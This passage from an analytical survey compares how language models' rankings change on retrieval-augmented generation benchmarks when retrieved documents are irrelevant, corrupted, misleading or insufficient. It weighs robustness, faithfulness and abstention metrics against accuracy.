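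On specialised questions, some models began to produce gibberish as the number of passages grew, even when all the passages were relevant, so irrelevant documents don't explain every decline. Those models apparently had trouble with the length of the prompt or its technical vocabulary. An operator who saw only a low stability score might filter out irrelevant passages, which wouldn't fix this problem.

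The effect of changing the retriever was more uniform. The preprint compares ColBERT with BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question:

| Questions | Relevant passages in top 5, BM25 | Relevant passages in top 5, ColBERT | Average F1 gain with ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8.0% | 25.7% | 9 points |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 49.9% | 4 points |
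| BioASQ | 19.6% | 20.7% | 4 points |

The F1 gains are averages over all the models, so they don't show whether any two models swapped ranks. But Hsia and colleagues report that retrievers, rerankers and prompts affected performance without fundamentally changing which models handled more documents well. Their results suggest that changing the number of retrieved documents is more likely to reorder the models than changing the retriever, which mostly raises or lowers scores.

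The conference summary of *RAGGED* goes further and says that handling unnecessary information matters more than better retrieval. That may be true of how performance changes with k, but it is harder to accept as general advice on improving a system, since a better retriever added 9 points on Natural Questions with the same model.

### When the search misses the answer

Even a good search often fails to return the passage that holds the answer, and models differ in how they handle this. The preprint of *RAGGED* separately examines the questions for which the search missed that passage. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, almost every model answered these questions worse with the retrieved documents than with none. The exceptions were the FLAN models, which did better with retrieval than without it at every retrieval size.

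Sometimes the search had found the right Wikipedia page but the wrong paragraph. With five documents, average accuracy on these Google queries was:

| Model family | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FLAN | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku | 3% |

Llama 3 scored half as much as its predecessor, Llama 2. The researchers suggest that the FLAN models were better at using keywords and other clues in passages that didn't contain the full answer.

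This advantage could change an overall ranking. With five documents, ColBERT found the right page for 54.4% of the Google queries and the right paragraph for 25.7%, so it found the right page but not the right paragraph for about 29%. The FLAN models' 12-point lead over Llama 2 on these queries amounts to about 3.4 points of total accuracy. Llama 2 would have to lead by nearly 5 points across all the other queries to offset this.

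The instructions account for some of the low scores. The prompt told models to answer from the documents, so a model that said the documents didn't contain the answer was following instructions but got no credit. The researchers also stopped each output after 10 tokens, which could cut off a wordy model before the answer. Both choices favour the FLAN models if, as seems likely, they gave short answers and seldom declined. To check this, a tester would need to count refusals separately and allow longer outputs.

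On biomedical questions, when the search missed the relevant passage, GPT-3.5 beat its baseline with five or more documents, and the 7B version of Llama 2 beat its baseline with every number of documents tested. Both models had fallen below their baselines on the Google queries. A ranking of models by how well they perform when searches fail on general questions may therefore not hold for a medical collection.

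### Reworded questions and weaker evidence

The way users phrase a question can also weaken a search. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) tests this with redundant wording, a more formal tone, ambiguous phrasing and two levels of typing errors. Even minor changes made common retrievers perform considerably worse.

Retrieving more documents (a larger k) gives the search more chances to find the right passage, but it also adds irrelevant passages to the prompt, because each question has only a few relevant ones. Most HotpotQA questions depend on two passages, so at least 3 of 5 retrieved documents, or 8 of 10, are irrelevant even if the search works perfectly. The effect of a larger k on word-overlap F1 differed between kinds of rewording, so a retrieval size that suits questions with typing errors may not suit ambiguous ones.

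These results concern falling scores, and they don't establish that reworded questions change which model is best. When several models share a retriever, a rewording that makes it miss the answer harms all of them at once, although a model that knows the answer unaided may lose less. To learn whether the models themselves respond differently to the wording, a tester can change the two inputs separately:

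| Question used for the search | Question shown to the model | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Normal accuracy |
| Reworded | Original | Effect of retrieving different documents |
| Original | Reworded | Effect of the wording on the model |
| Reworded | Reworded | Combined effect, as a user would experience it |

If two models swap ranks only when the search uses the reworded question, they differ in how they handle the new documents. If they swap ranks when only the models see the rewording, the cause is how they read the question, and a better retriever won't restore the original order.

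*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) weakens the evidence more directly, by replacing some of the retrieved chunks with random ones. The text of each chunk stays as it was, so this imitates a poor search rather than a false document. Averaged over four system set-ups, the results were:

| | 10% noise | 30% noise | Relative fall |
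|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that found relevant evidence | 71.1% | 56.1% | 21% |
| Word-overlap F1 of the answers | 0.548 | 0.442 | 19% |

Answer quality fell in nearly the same proportion as the share of searches with relevant evidence. Missing evidence could therefore explain most of the decline, even if the random chunks never misled the model. Like other tests with random passages, this one may also understate the harm that closely related passages do.

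The averages show scores falling gradually but do not rank the models. The study did find that system settings ranked differently by search quality than by answer quality. Retrieving more broadly could give the best search results, but the best answers sometimes came from other settings. An operator who tuned the system by search quality alone could therefore miss the settings that produced the best answers.

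## Whether rankings differ when documents are wrong

A false statement in a retrieved document can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even when the document is relevant to the question. Such errors get into company collections through typos, faulty scans and outdated pages. The retriever does little to filter them out, because the false version of a page usually matches the question about as closely as the true one.

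RAGStress, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues used earlier to illustrate absolute and relative drops, provides the most direct evidence on how wrong documents affect rankings. Each of its five models answered the same 700 questions under the same 15 conditions, so the model rankings under any two conditions can be compared.

### The design of RAGStress

The multiple-choice questions come from all 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU. Yang and colleagues turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article that repeats the question, states which option is correct and lists all four. They then had Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, write 12 corrupted versions of each article, using four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity (subtle, moderate and obvious):

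- Factual corruption names a wrong option as the correct one.
- Contradiction keeps the right answer but adds a statement that a different option is correct.
- Numeric typos change a digit in the correct answer but keep its letter.
- Relevance poisoning keeps the right answer and adds two or three sentences on another topic.

All 182,546 documents are in one index, and a filter limits which ones each search can return. The test of subtle contradictions, for example, retrieves only subtle contradictions. Each prompt contains five documents, but each question has only one document of each kind and severity, so at most one of the five is about the question asked.

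The other three conditions are no documents, clean documents only, and a mixed condition with no filter, in which about 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For conditions with corrupted documents, it is averaged over the three severities.

| | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78.6 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
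| Clean | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Mixed | 95.0 | 91.3 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 74.7 |
| Relevance poisoning | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typos | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 65.0 | 51.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |

### What clean and unaided accuracy predict

Without documents, Qwen3-32B is more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 (83.1% to 78.6%). With false documents, Opus is more accurate (about 75% to about 30%). The false documents must therefore have overturned at least 64% of the answers that Qwen got right without documents (53.2 of 83.1 points), and at least 5% of those that Opus got right.

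Kendall's τ between the ranking without documents and the ranking under factual corruption is 0.4, because 7 of the 10 pairs of models are in the same order and 3 are reversed. Between the ranking with clean documents and the ranking under factual corruption, τ is 0, because 5 pairs are in the same order and 5 are reversed.

We can learn little about the models from the zero, because their scores on clean documents are too close to rank them reliably. Qwen answered all 700 questions correctly, DeepSeek R1 missed one, Opus two, Sonnet four and Llama ten. The clean documents state the answer, so any model that can copy it will score close to 100%. A different sample of questions could easily put the top four in another order. The clean scores do show that a test can be too easy to reveal a 45-point difference between two models.

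Five models are also too few for τ to be precise. One more reversed pair lowers it by 0.2, and two unrelated rankings of five models would have a τ of 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time. Llama comes last in every row of the table, so the four pairs that include it agree in every comparison. Among the other four models, the ranking under factual corruption has a τ of 0 with the ranking by accuracy without documents and −0.67 with the ranking by clean accuracy.

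Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy without retrieval does not predict robustness to corrupted retrieval, and they call their evidence illustrative because it covers only five systems. Both the conclusion and the caveat seem right. The reversal between Opus and Qwen is far too large to be sampling error, and one such case is enough to show that a buyer can't rely on accuracy without retrieval to choose a robust model, but it doesn't show how often doing so would lead to the wrong choice.

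The five models ranked in the same order at all three severity levels, under both factual corruption and contradiction. Severity did affect some of the scores, though not always in the expected direction. Sonnet answered correctly about 56% of the time with subtle or obvious contradictions but only 41% of the time with moderate ones. Haiku wrote the contradictions and no human checked their severity labels, so the moderate ones may have been the most persuasive.

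Contradictions are also easier to interpret than the other corruptions, because the document contains both the right answer and a wrong one. A model that chose between the two at random would score about 50%. Sonnet scored 51%, although it answered 87% of the questions correctly without documents. Qwen and Llama scored below 50%, so they must have followed the added statement more often than the original one. Opus scored 10.6 points higher with these documents than with none.

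### Mixed errors and the worst case

The mixed condition looks more realistic than the filtered ones because a company's collection is unlikely to contain only false documents. But Yang and colleagues warn against using it to measure worst-case robustness. They say that performance in the mixed condition and worst-case robustness are distinct properties, and that treating them as one reverses the ranking of systems.

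Their own table gives almost no support for the claim about rankings. Moving from the mixed condition to factual corruption swaps one pair, DeepSeek R1 and Sonnet, for a τ of 0.8. Under factual corruption those two are 1.8 points apart, and each score at a single severity has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Moving from the mixed condition to contradiction swaps no pairs at all (τ = 1). The order is also unchanged if "worst case" means the lowest of each model's 12 scores with corrupted documents:

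| | Mixed | Lowest corrupted score | Condition with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 73.3% | Factual corruption, moderate |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.3% | 49.6% | Factual corruption, obvious |
| Sonnet 4 | 82.4% | 41.1% | Contradiction, moderate |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.6% | 29.3% | Factual corruption, obvious |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 23.1% | Contradiction, moderate |

The warning still holds for the size of the scores. Sonnet and Qwen score within a point of each other in the mixed condition, so a buyer might choose the cheaper one. But Sonnet leads by 22 points under factual corruption.

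The mixed condition is milder than its 79% share of corrupted documents suggests. Of the 13 versions of each article, only the three factual corruptions don't support the right option. The clean version and those with typos or irrelevant additions support it, and the contradictions give it alongside a wrong one. A prompt also contains about one clean document on average, so a model can often find the right answer by comparing documents. In the factual corruption condition, it has no true version to compare and has to rely on what it learned in training.

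Even so, Sonnet's accuracy was 4.3 points lower with the mixed documents than without retrieval, and Qwen's was 1.5 points lower. The other three models gained between 14 and 32 points. Sonnet and Qwen fell from first and second without documents to third and fourth with the mixed documents. Someone who chose a model for an unchecked collection by its accuracy without retrieval would therefore have picked one that retrieval makes less accurate.

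### Accuracy under more conditions

These reversals are all between accuracy figures, so they do not by themselves call for a separate robustness score. Because the models' clean scores are nearly equal, ranking them by their drop from clean accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Under factual corruption, the drops are 25.0 points for Opus, 47.2 for Sonnet, 49.5 for DeepSeek R1, 70.1 for Qwen and 71.4 for Llama, which matches the order of accuracy. The orders also match in the mixed condition and under contradiction. They differ with numeric typos, where Qwen is 0.3 points more accurate than Sonnet but has a drop 0.3 points larger.

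Yang and colleagues also use a mislead rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly with clean documents that the model gets wrong when the documents are corrupted. For the same reason, this rate adds little. Yang and colleagues report that factual corruption and contradiction misled models on 25% to 72% of these questions, but that range can't include Opus under contradiction, where it got only 10.8% of all questions wrong.

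This concedes a good deal to those who would report only accuracy. A table of accuracy under several conditions shows every reversal in RAGStress, and the mixed row alone gives nearly the same order as the harshest tests. The expected-score argument also works well here. Suppose that a collection is clean except that a fraction w of questions bring up a factually corrupted document. The accuracies in per cent are then:

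Opus: 99.7 − 25.0w

Qwen: 100.0 − 70.1w

Opus overtakes Qwen once w exceeds 0.3/45.1, or about 0.7%. An operator who expects more than one question in 150 to bring up a false document should choose Opus, and doesn't need a robustness score to decide.

The concession doesn't apply to a single accuracy figure from a clean test, which is what many leaderboards report. It also saves testers little work, because to measure accuracy under corruption they must produce the corrupted documents and run every model on them, which is most of the work of measuring robustness.

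The choice of score matters more if the drop is measured from accuracy without documents. Under factual corruption, the drops from smallest to largest are Opus (3.9 points), Llama (15.1), DeepSeek R1 (26.7), Sonnet (34.5) and Qwen (53.2). Llama moves from last place to second, although it is right only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing. A buyer who chose by these drops would prefer Llama to Sonnet, even though Sonnet is right almost twice as often on the same false documents.

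### Limits of the RAGStress results

The test's scores are a poor guide to how a working system would perform. The questions are multiple-choice, so the model sees the right answer among the options, whereas most RAG systems have to write an answer from scratch. The documents are also made from the test questions, so each one names an option as correct, which few real documents do. This probably makes clean documents more helpful than usual and false ones more harmful.

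Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the errors, and two of the five models tested are also Claude models. Those two might be more or less likely to accept errors written in Haiku's style. Yang and colleagues leave this to a future test with another generator. The results show no general advantage for Claude models, since Sonnet did about as well as DeepSeek R1 under factual corruption and worse under contradiction.

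The two Claude models ran through a service that combines retrieval and generation, while Qwen received documents from a separate retrieval step. Some of the gap between Opus and Qwen may therefore also come from how the service presented the documents. That can't explain the 22-point gap between Opus and Sonnet, which used the same kind of service.

The scoring program may have underrated models that noticed errors in the documents, because it took the first A, B, C or D in the output as the answer. An output such as "The document says B, but the correct answer is C" would count as B. This can't have happened often with clean documents, or the scores would not be so close to 100%, but false documents give a model a reason to comment before it answers. The prompt did not warn the models about errors or tell them to trust the documents, and whether a model should resist its documents depends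 on the system it is used in.

### Misleading posts and unequal starting points

False documents outside a laboratory rarely name the wrong option so plainly. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind RARE, tests models on natural errors. The models had to say whether 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, were true or false. The documents were 16,331 posts from the discussion site Reddit, found by searching for each claim.

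To sort the posts, the group gave GPT-4 one post at a time and asked it to judge the claim. They labelled a post supporting if GPT-4 then gave the right verdict, misleading if it gave the wrong one, and unrelated if it found the post had no bearing on the claim. About 11% of the posts were misleading by this definition. The resulting dataset, RAGuard, allows a comparison of eight models, with accuracy again in per cent:

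| | No posts | Top post | Top five posts | Misleading posts only | Drop, first column to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 | 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 | 25.7 |
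| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 | 12.8 |

(The drops come from unrounded scores.)

Every model did worse with posts than without, even though the prompts warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. With the single best-matching post, the models ranked in nearly the same order as without posts (τ = 0.86). With five posts, τ fell to 0.57, mainly because DeepSeek R1 dropped from second place to sixth. With only misleading posts, the ranking had no correlation with the one without posts (τ = 0). One explanation for this gradual change is that the share of prompts containing a misleading post also rose. The search returned a misleading post for 21% of claims when it retrieved one post, and at least one for 45% when it retrieved five.

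Unlike in RAGStress, ranking by accuracy and ranking by smallest drop give clearly different orders here. With misleading posts only, τ between the two rankings is 0.5, because the models' starting accuracies ranged from 57% to 75%. Zeng and colleagues call GPT-4o the most robust model overall, since it lost only 31.7% of its starting accuracy. GPT-4o was the most accurate model on misleading posts, but OLMo-1B lost less, both in points and as a percentage (22.6%). The worst drop also depends on the measure, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the most points but Mistral lost the largest share of its starting accuracy.

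OLMo's small drop in accuracy is not a reason to choose it, because its accuracy was only 7 points above chance to begin with. Ranking the models by accuracy with misleading posts gives a more sensible first choice, GPT-4o, though this ranking also puts OLMo second.

The column for misleading posts is also not a natural sample, because it includes only posts after which GPT-4 had given a wrong verdict. This selection didn't obviously disadvantage OpenAI's later model, GPT-4o, which ranked first. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabeled some of the posts, Claude agreed substantially with GPT-4 (κ = 0.79) and Gemini agreed moderately (κ = 0.65), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

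A bigger problem is that only 788 claims have a misleading post, while the scores without posts appear to cover all 2,648. If those 788 claims are harder than the rest, part of each drop comes from the claims rather than the posts. The columns for the top post and top five posts avoid this, and they show much smaller changes in rank.

### When the question changes and the documents do not

Retrieved documents can also be accurate but wrong for the question asked. An accurate guideline on mild fever in infants can be harmful if the model applies it to a baby whose other symptoms call for hospital treatment. In *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such differences. Their medical team wrote 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The second case in each pair changes just enough details of the first, such as a symptom or its timing, to change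 the correct diagnosis.

They report three figures. Base accuracy is the share of first cases that the model diagnoses correctly. The bias trap rate is the share of those successes that are followed by a wrong diagnosis of the second case. Robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both cases right. The third follows from the other two:

robust accuracy = base accuracy × (1 − bias trap rate)

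The bias trap rate thus has the same form as a loss rate, but this test requires a model to change its answer when the correct answer changes, while RAGStress requires it to keep an answer that is still correct.

| | Base accuracy | Bias trap rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
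| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary RAG | 77.4% | 39.9% | 46.5% |

The first five models ran without retrieval, and their ranking was mostly the same on base and robust accuracy (τ = 0.8). Only Kimi and Nemotron swapped places, and their robust accuracy differed by three of 217 pairs. The rankings agree partly because a model must diagnose the first case correctly to score on either measure.

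GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o with retrieval both diagnosed 77.4% of the first cases correctly, but their robust accuracies differ by 11 points. Factual corruption similarly broke a tie between Sonnet and Qwen in RAGStress.

Adewuyi and colleagues say that ordinary RAG doesn't help, because GPT-4o with retrieval had about the same bias trap rate as Kimi without it. But these are different models, and the paper reports no result for GPT-4o without retrieval, so the effect of the documents is unknown. Their explanation is still plausible, which is that the two cases in a pair have nearly identical vectors, with a similarity of about 0.94, so the retriever tends to return the same documents for both.

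Their own method extracts the clinical details from each case and searches again for any that the first search missed. It also instructs the model to form its diagnosis before consulting the documents. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6's robust accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.0%, while its base accuracy slipped from 82.0% to 81.6%. A buyer comparing the two set-ups on base accuracy alone would have seen no reason to use the method.

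### Irrelevant documents and the choice of retrieval method

A company often chooses a model first and then compares retrieval methods. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) ranked eight retrieval methods. Seven used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The eighth, FiD, needs a different architecture, so it used a smaller T5 model. They turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions and measured both accuracy and uncertainty. They measured uncertainty as the average number of answer options a method must keep to include the right one about 90% of the time.

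Averaged over the datasets, the more accurate methods were also the more certain (r = −0.76), but this correlation depends heavily on FiD, which was far less accurate than the rest. Without FiD, the correlation calculated from the study's table is only −0.33, which is weak grounds for omitting a second column. REPLUG, which reads each document separately and combines the resulting probabilities, was about as accurate as the leading methods but kept about one more option on its list.

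In a further test on three datasets, Nguyen and colleagues added ten randomly chosen documents to the ten that each method retrieved. The additions were irrelevant but not false, so this is a milder test than RAGStress or RAGuard in principle. Its effect depended almost entirely on the dataset:

| | ODEX, before → after | LCA, before → after | DialFact, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
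| Ordinary RAG | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.76 → 0.22 | 0.72 → 0.47 |
| Fusion | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.22 | 0.71 → 0.47 |
| HyDE | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.73 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.44 |
| RAT | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.52 |

On ODEX, a set of simple programming tasks, no method's accuracy changed by more than 0.02. Llama already solved 88% of these tasks without documents, so it had little need for good documents and could ignore bad ones. The ranking on ODEX barely matters because all the methods except FiD are within a few points of each other.

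On LCA, where the task is to write the message that describes a change to a program, the irrelevant documents removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval. Fusion, which searches with several rewordings of the question, had led by 6 points but fell from 0.82 to 0.22. HyDE, which searches with a made-up answer, then scored highest at 0.29. This is weak evidence that the ranking changes, because the test has only 82 questions, so a seven-point gap is about six questions.

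The change on DialFact, which tests whether claims made in conversation are true, was measured on 1,000 questions. When the irrelevant documents were added, RAT, which drafts its reasoning and then revises it with retrieved documents, rose from seventh of the eight methods to first. Its accuracy was 0.52, against 0.47 for the next best, and it was the only method still ahead of Llama without retrieval. A company that expects its searches to return many irrelevant documents might prefer RAT for this kind of task. On LCA, however, RAT was one of the two worst methods under the same condition, so its advantage may not carry over to another collection.

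## Whether robustness is one property or several

A model can cope well with one kind of change in its documents and badly with another, so "robust" means little until someone states what should stay the same and what may change. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a claim of robustness in machine learning has to name four things, and Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, cites their account as a unified analysis of the term. An online shop that uses RAG to answer customers' questions might name them like this:

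| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What should stay stable | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Modifier | What changes | The documents in the prompt |
| Domain | Which changes count | 5 to 20 help pages, in any order |
| Tolerance | How far the target may move | 2 percentage points |

Let T be the normal value of the target and T_m its value when someone sets the modifier to m. The target is robust if

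d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in the domain

where d is a distance and α is the tolerance. If the shop's assistant normally answers 80% of questions correctly, it is robust in this sense when its accuracy stays between 78% and 82% at every size and in every order. A single setting with 77% makes the claim false, however rarely the shop uses that setting.

The three scores from Cao and colleagues differ from this definition because they are averages, so a model can have an NDR of 0.95 even if nearly all its losses occur at one retrieval size. NDR and RSR also count only falls, whereas a distance treats a rise of five points the same as a fall of five. These two scores therefore measure whether retrieval does harm, and only ROR measures stability.

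It matters just as much whether the target is a stable answer or stable accuracy. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and updates the help page. An assistant that still says 30 would count as robust on a test that compares answers, even though it is now wrong, while a test that compares accuracy scores would favor an assistant that switched to 14.

### Stable answers and good answers

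Freiesleben and Grote point out that robustness is trivial when the modifier has no effect on the target. They mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model supposedly relied on. Some of these maps hardly changed when researchers altered the model, so their stability was a defect.

Apart from random variation between runs, a model that ignores every document scores 1 on NDR, RSR and ROR, but its accuracy never rises above the no-retrieval baseline. The early definition by Yoran and colleagues would have excluded this model because it required relevant documents to improve the answers, while NDR requires only that answers get no worse.

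Whether a model ought to change its answer depends on who is right. There are four cases, and the usual scores reward different behaviour in them:

| Model alone | Document | Accuracy rewards | NDR rewards | Faithfulness rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The shared answer | The shared answer | The shared answer |
| Right | Wrong | The model's own answer | The model's own answer | The document's answer |
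| Wrong | Right | The document's answer | Any answer | The document's answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither answer | Any answer | The document's answer |

ROR rewards an unchanged result in all four cases, whatever that result is.

Take 100 questions, of which 40 fall in the first case, 10 in the second, 40 in the third and 10 in the fourth. Three simple models would score as follows, if the one that chooses well follows the document when both are wrong:

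| | Ignores documents | Copies documents | Chooses well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| NDR | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Answers that agree with the document | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| Loss rate | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Gain rate | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The first and third models have the same NDR, although they differ by 40 correct answers. The copying model scores highest on faithfulness. The loss and gain rates together distinguish all three models, because the loss rate covers the first two cases and the gain rate covers the other two.

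### When robustness counts as unfaithfulness

A model that rejects a false document counts as robust in most of the tests described so far, but it would fail a test of faithfulness. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of models that detect hallucinations and safety problems, reproduces a typical grading prompt. The grader must fail any answer that contradicts the supplied text or adds information to it, so even a true addition from memory is an error.

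The benchmark FaithEval applies the same standard to 4,992 pairs of questions and texts. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests that includes it, FaithEval has three kinds of task. If the text lacks the answer, the model should reply "unknown" or similar. If the text contradicts itself, the model should report the conflict instead of picking a side. If the text makes a claim contrary to fact, the model should answer as though the claim were true. The counterfactual test in RGB rewards correcting such claims, so a model can't do well on both tests unless it is told whether to accept the claims or correct them.

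Each standard suits some users. A lawyer who asks what notice period a draft contract specifies wants the figure in the draft, even if it is a misprint, because a model that silently substituted the usual figure would hide the error. A nurse who asks for a drug's maximum dose needs the true figure.

Grading models on faithfulness to the documents instead of correctness can reverse the ranking of recent models. When the documents in RAGStress were false, Qwen3-32B must have followed most of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 can have followed no more than about a quarter. Qwen would therefore score much higher on faithfulness, although Opus gave far more correct answers.

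### Measuring both kinds of conflict

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested models both when the document was wrong and when the model's own answer was wrong. They objected that a model can easily pass a test with only false documents by ignoring all documents. Their roughly 1,300 questions concern drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with one document that contained the answer, which they then altered by varying amounts, for example by multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 or replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones.

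In one question, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference. It answered 20 mg without a document. When a document gave the dose as 30 mg or 45 mg, it adopted that figure, but when the document gave 300 mg, it returned to 20 mg. NDR would count all of these answers as successes, because the model's unaided answer was already wrong.

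The results below are percentages. The first two columns cover all questions, and the other three cover only questions where either the model or the document was right. The overall figures for Claude Sonnet and Gemini are calculated from their scores on each subject.

| | No document | Correct document | Kept own right answer | Followed wrong document | Adopted right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
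| Claude Opus | 46.3 | 93.9 | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 34.0 | 91.2 | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 24.7 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 94.1 | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4 | 87.9 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.8 | 80.5 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

These models are from 2024 and no longer useful for deciding what to buy, but the comparison of Claude Opus with GPT-4o is still instructive. The two scored within half a point of each other both without a document and with a correct one. When the document was wrong, GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with the false one almost twice as often as Opus did. Opus accepted corrections as readily as GPT-4o, so a general resistance to changing its answers does not explain the difference.

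Llama 3 followed wrong documents less often than GPT-4o, but it also kept fewer of its own correct answers. It gave some third answer in 26% of these cases, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4o. A test that measures only how often a model repeats the false statement would leave out these third answers and might make Llama 3 seem more robust.

A test that rewarded faithfulness to the retrieved documents would nearly reverse the order of the models. Kendall's τ between the ranking by how often models keep a correct answer and the ranking by how often they follow a wrong document is −0.73.

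Wu and colleagues also report an accuracy for these conflicts, the average of the "kept" and "adopted" columns. A model that always ignored documents, or always copied them, would score 100% in one column and 0% in the other, averaging 50%. A model can only beat 50% by telling good documents from bad ones. Claude Opus scored 74.3% and GPT-4o 61.5%, while GPT-3.5 (53.9%) and Llama 3 (50.0%) scored at or near 50%.

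How a model handles conflict therefore depends on how readily it trusts documents in general and how well it discriminates between them. The models were more likely to reject a document if its figure was far from their own, or if they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this to correct the models' choices. They put the probabilities of the answers given with and without the document on a common scale, then used them to choose between the two answers. GPT-4o's average rose to 75.4%. It followed wrong documents much less often but kept its own wrong answers about four times as often as before, so the correction both improved its discrimination and lowered its trust in documents.

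An operator can also use the prompt to change how much a model relies on retrieved documents. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt allowed it to use its own judgement than when the prompt required strict adherence. Benchmark scores for robustness or faithfulness therefore partly measure how closely a model follows its instructions.

### Showing the model its own draft

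The OwnKnow prompt in the study by Cao and colleagues shows the model its own draft answer so that it relies more on its own knowledge. The prompt generally made answers a little steadier, but it lowered the best accuracy for models outside the Claude family.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the draft acts as an anchor, which reduces variation. The four cases show why this has a price. An anchor protects a correct draft from a wrong document, and it also protects a wrong draft from a correct one. Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents:

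| | Ordinary prompt | With draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost | 6 | 3 |
| Correct answers gained | 16 | 11 |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 70% | 68% |
| NDR | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The draft halves the losses in this example, yet the user gets two fewer correct answers.

In the first version of the study, Cao and colleagues tried another prompt that should have improved discrimination instead. The model had to pick out the relevant documents and answer from those alone. Earlier researchers had found that this helped against irrelevant passages inserted by hand, but it did not improve robustness here. Cao and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant passages a real search returns are harder to recognise.

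The draft does not change with the number or order of retrieved documents, so it can raise NDR, RSR and ROR together. If all three scores rise, the model may have become better at reading documents or may just be relying on them less. Only accuracy with retrieval, or the gain rate, can distinguish these two cases.

### Declining to answer

In the remaining case, neither the model nor the documents supply the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, say that a model should ideally answer when the documents and its own knowledge are together enough, and decline otherwise.

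They call documents sufficient if some plausible answer follows from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille. The answer need not be true, so a false document can be sufficient. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge sufficiency automatically, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

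Adding documents made three leading models of the time less likely to decline:

| | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Many of the new answers were correct, but the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the documents were insufficient. NDR can't measure that harm under right-or-wrong scoring, because declining and answering wrongly both score 0, so a change from the first to the second counts as a tie. Gemini declined every question without documents, so its baseline was 0 and its NDR would have been 1 however it responded with them. Claude's NDR could not have fallen below 0.84.

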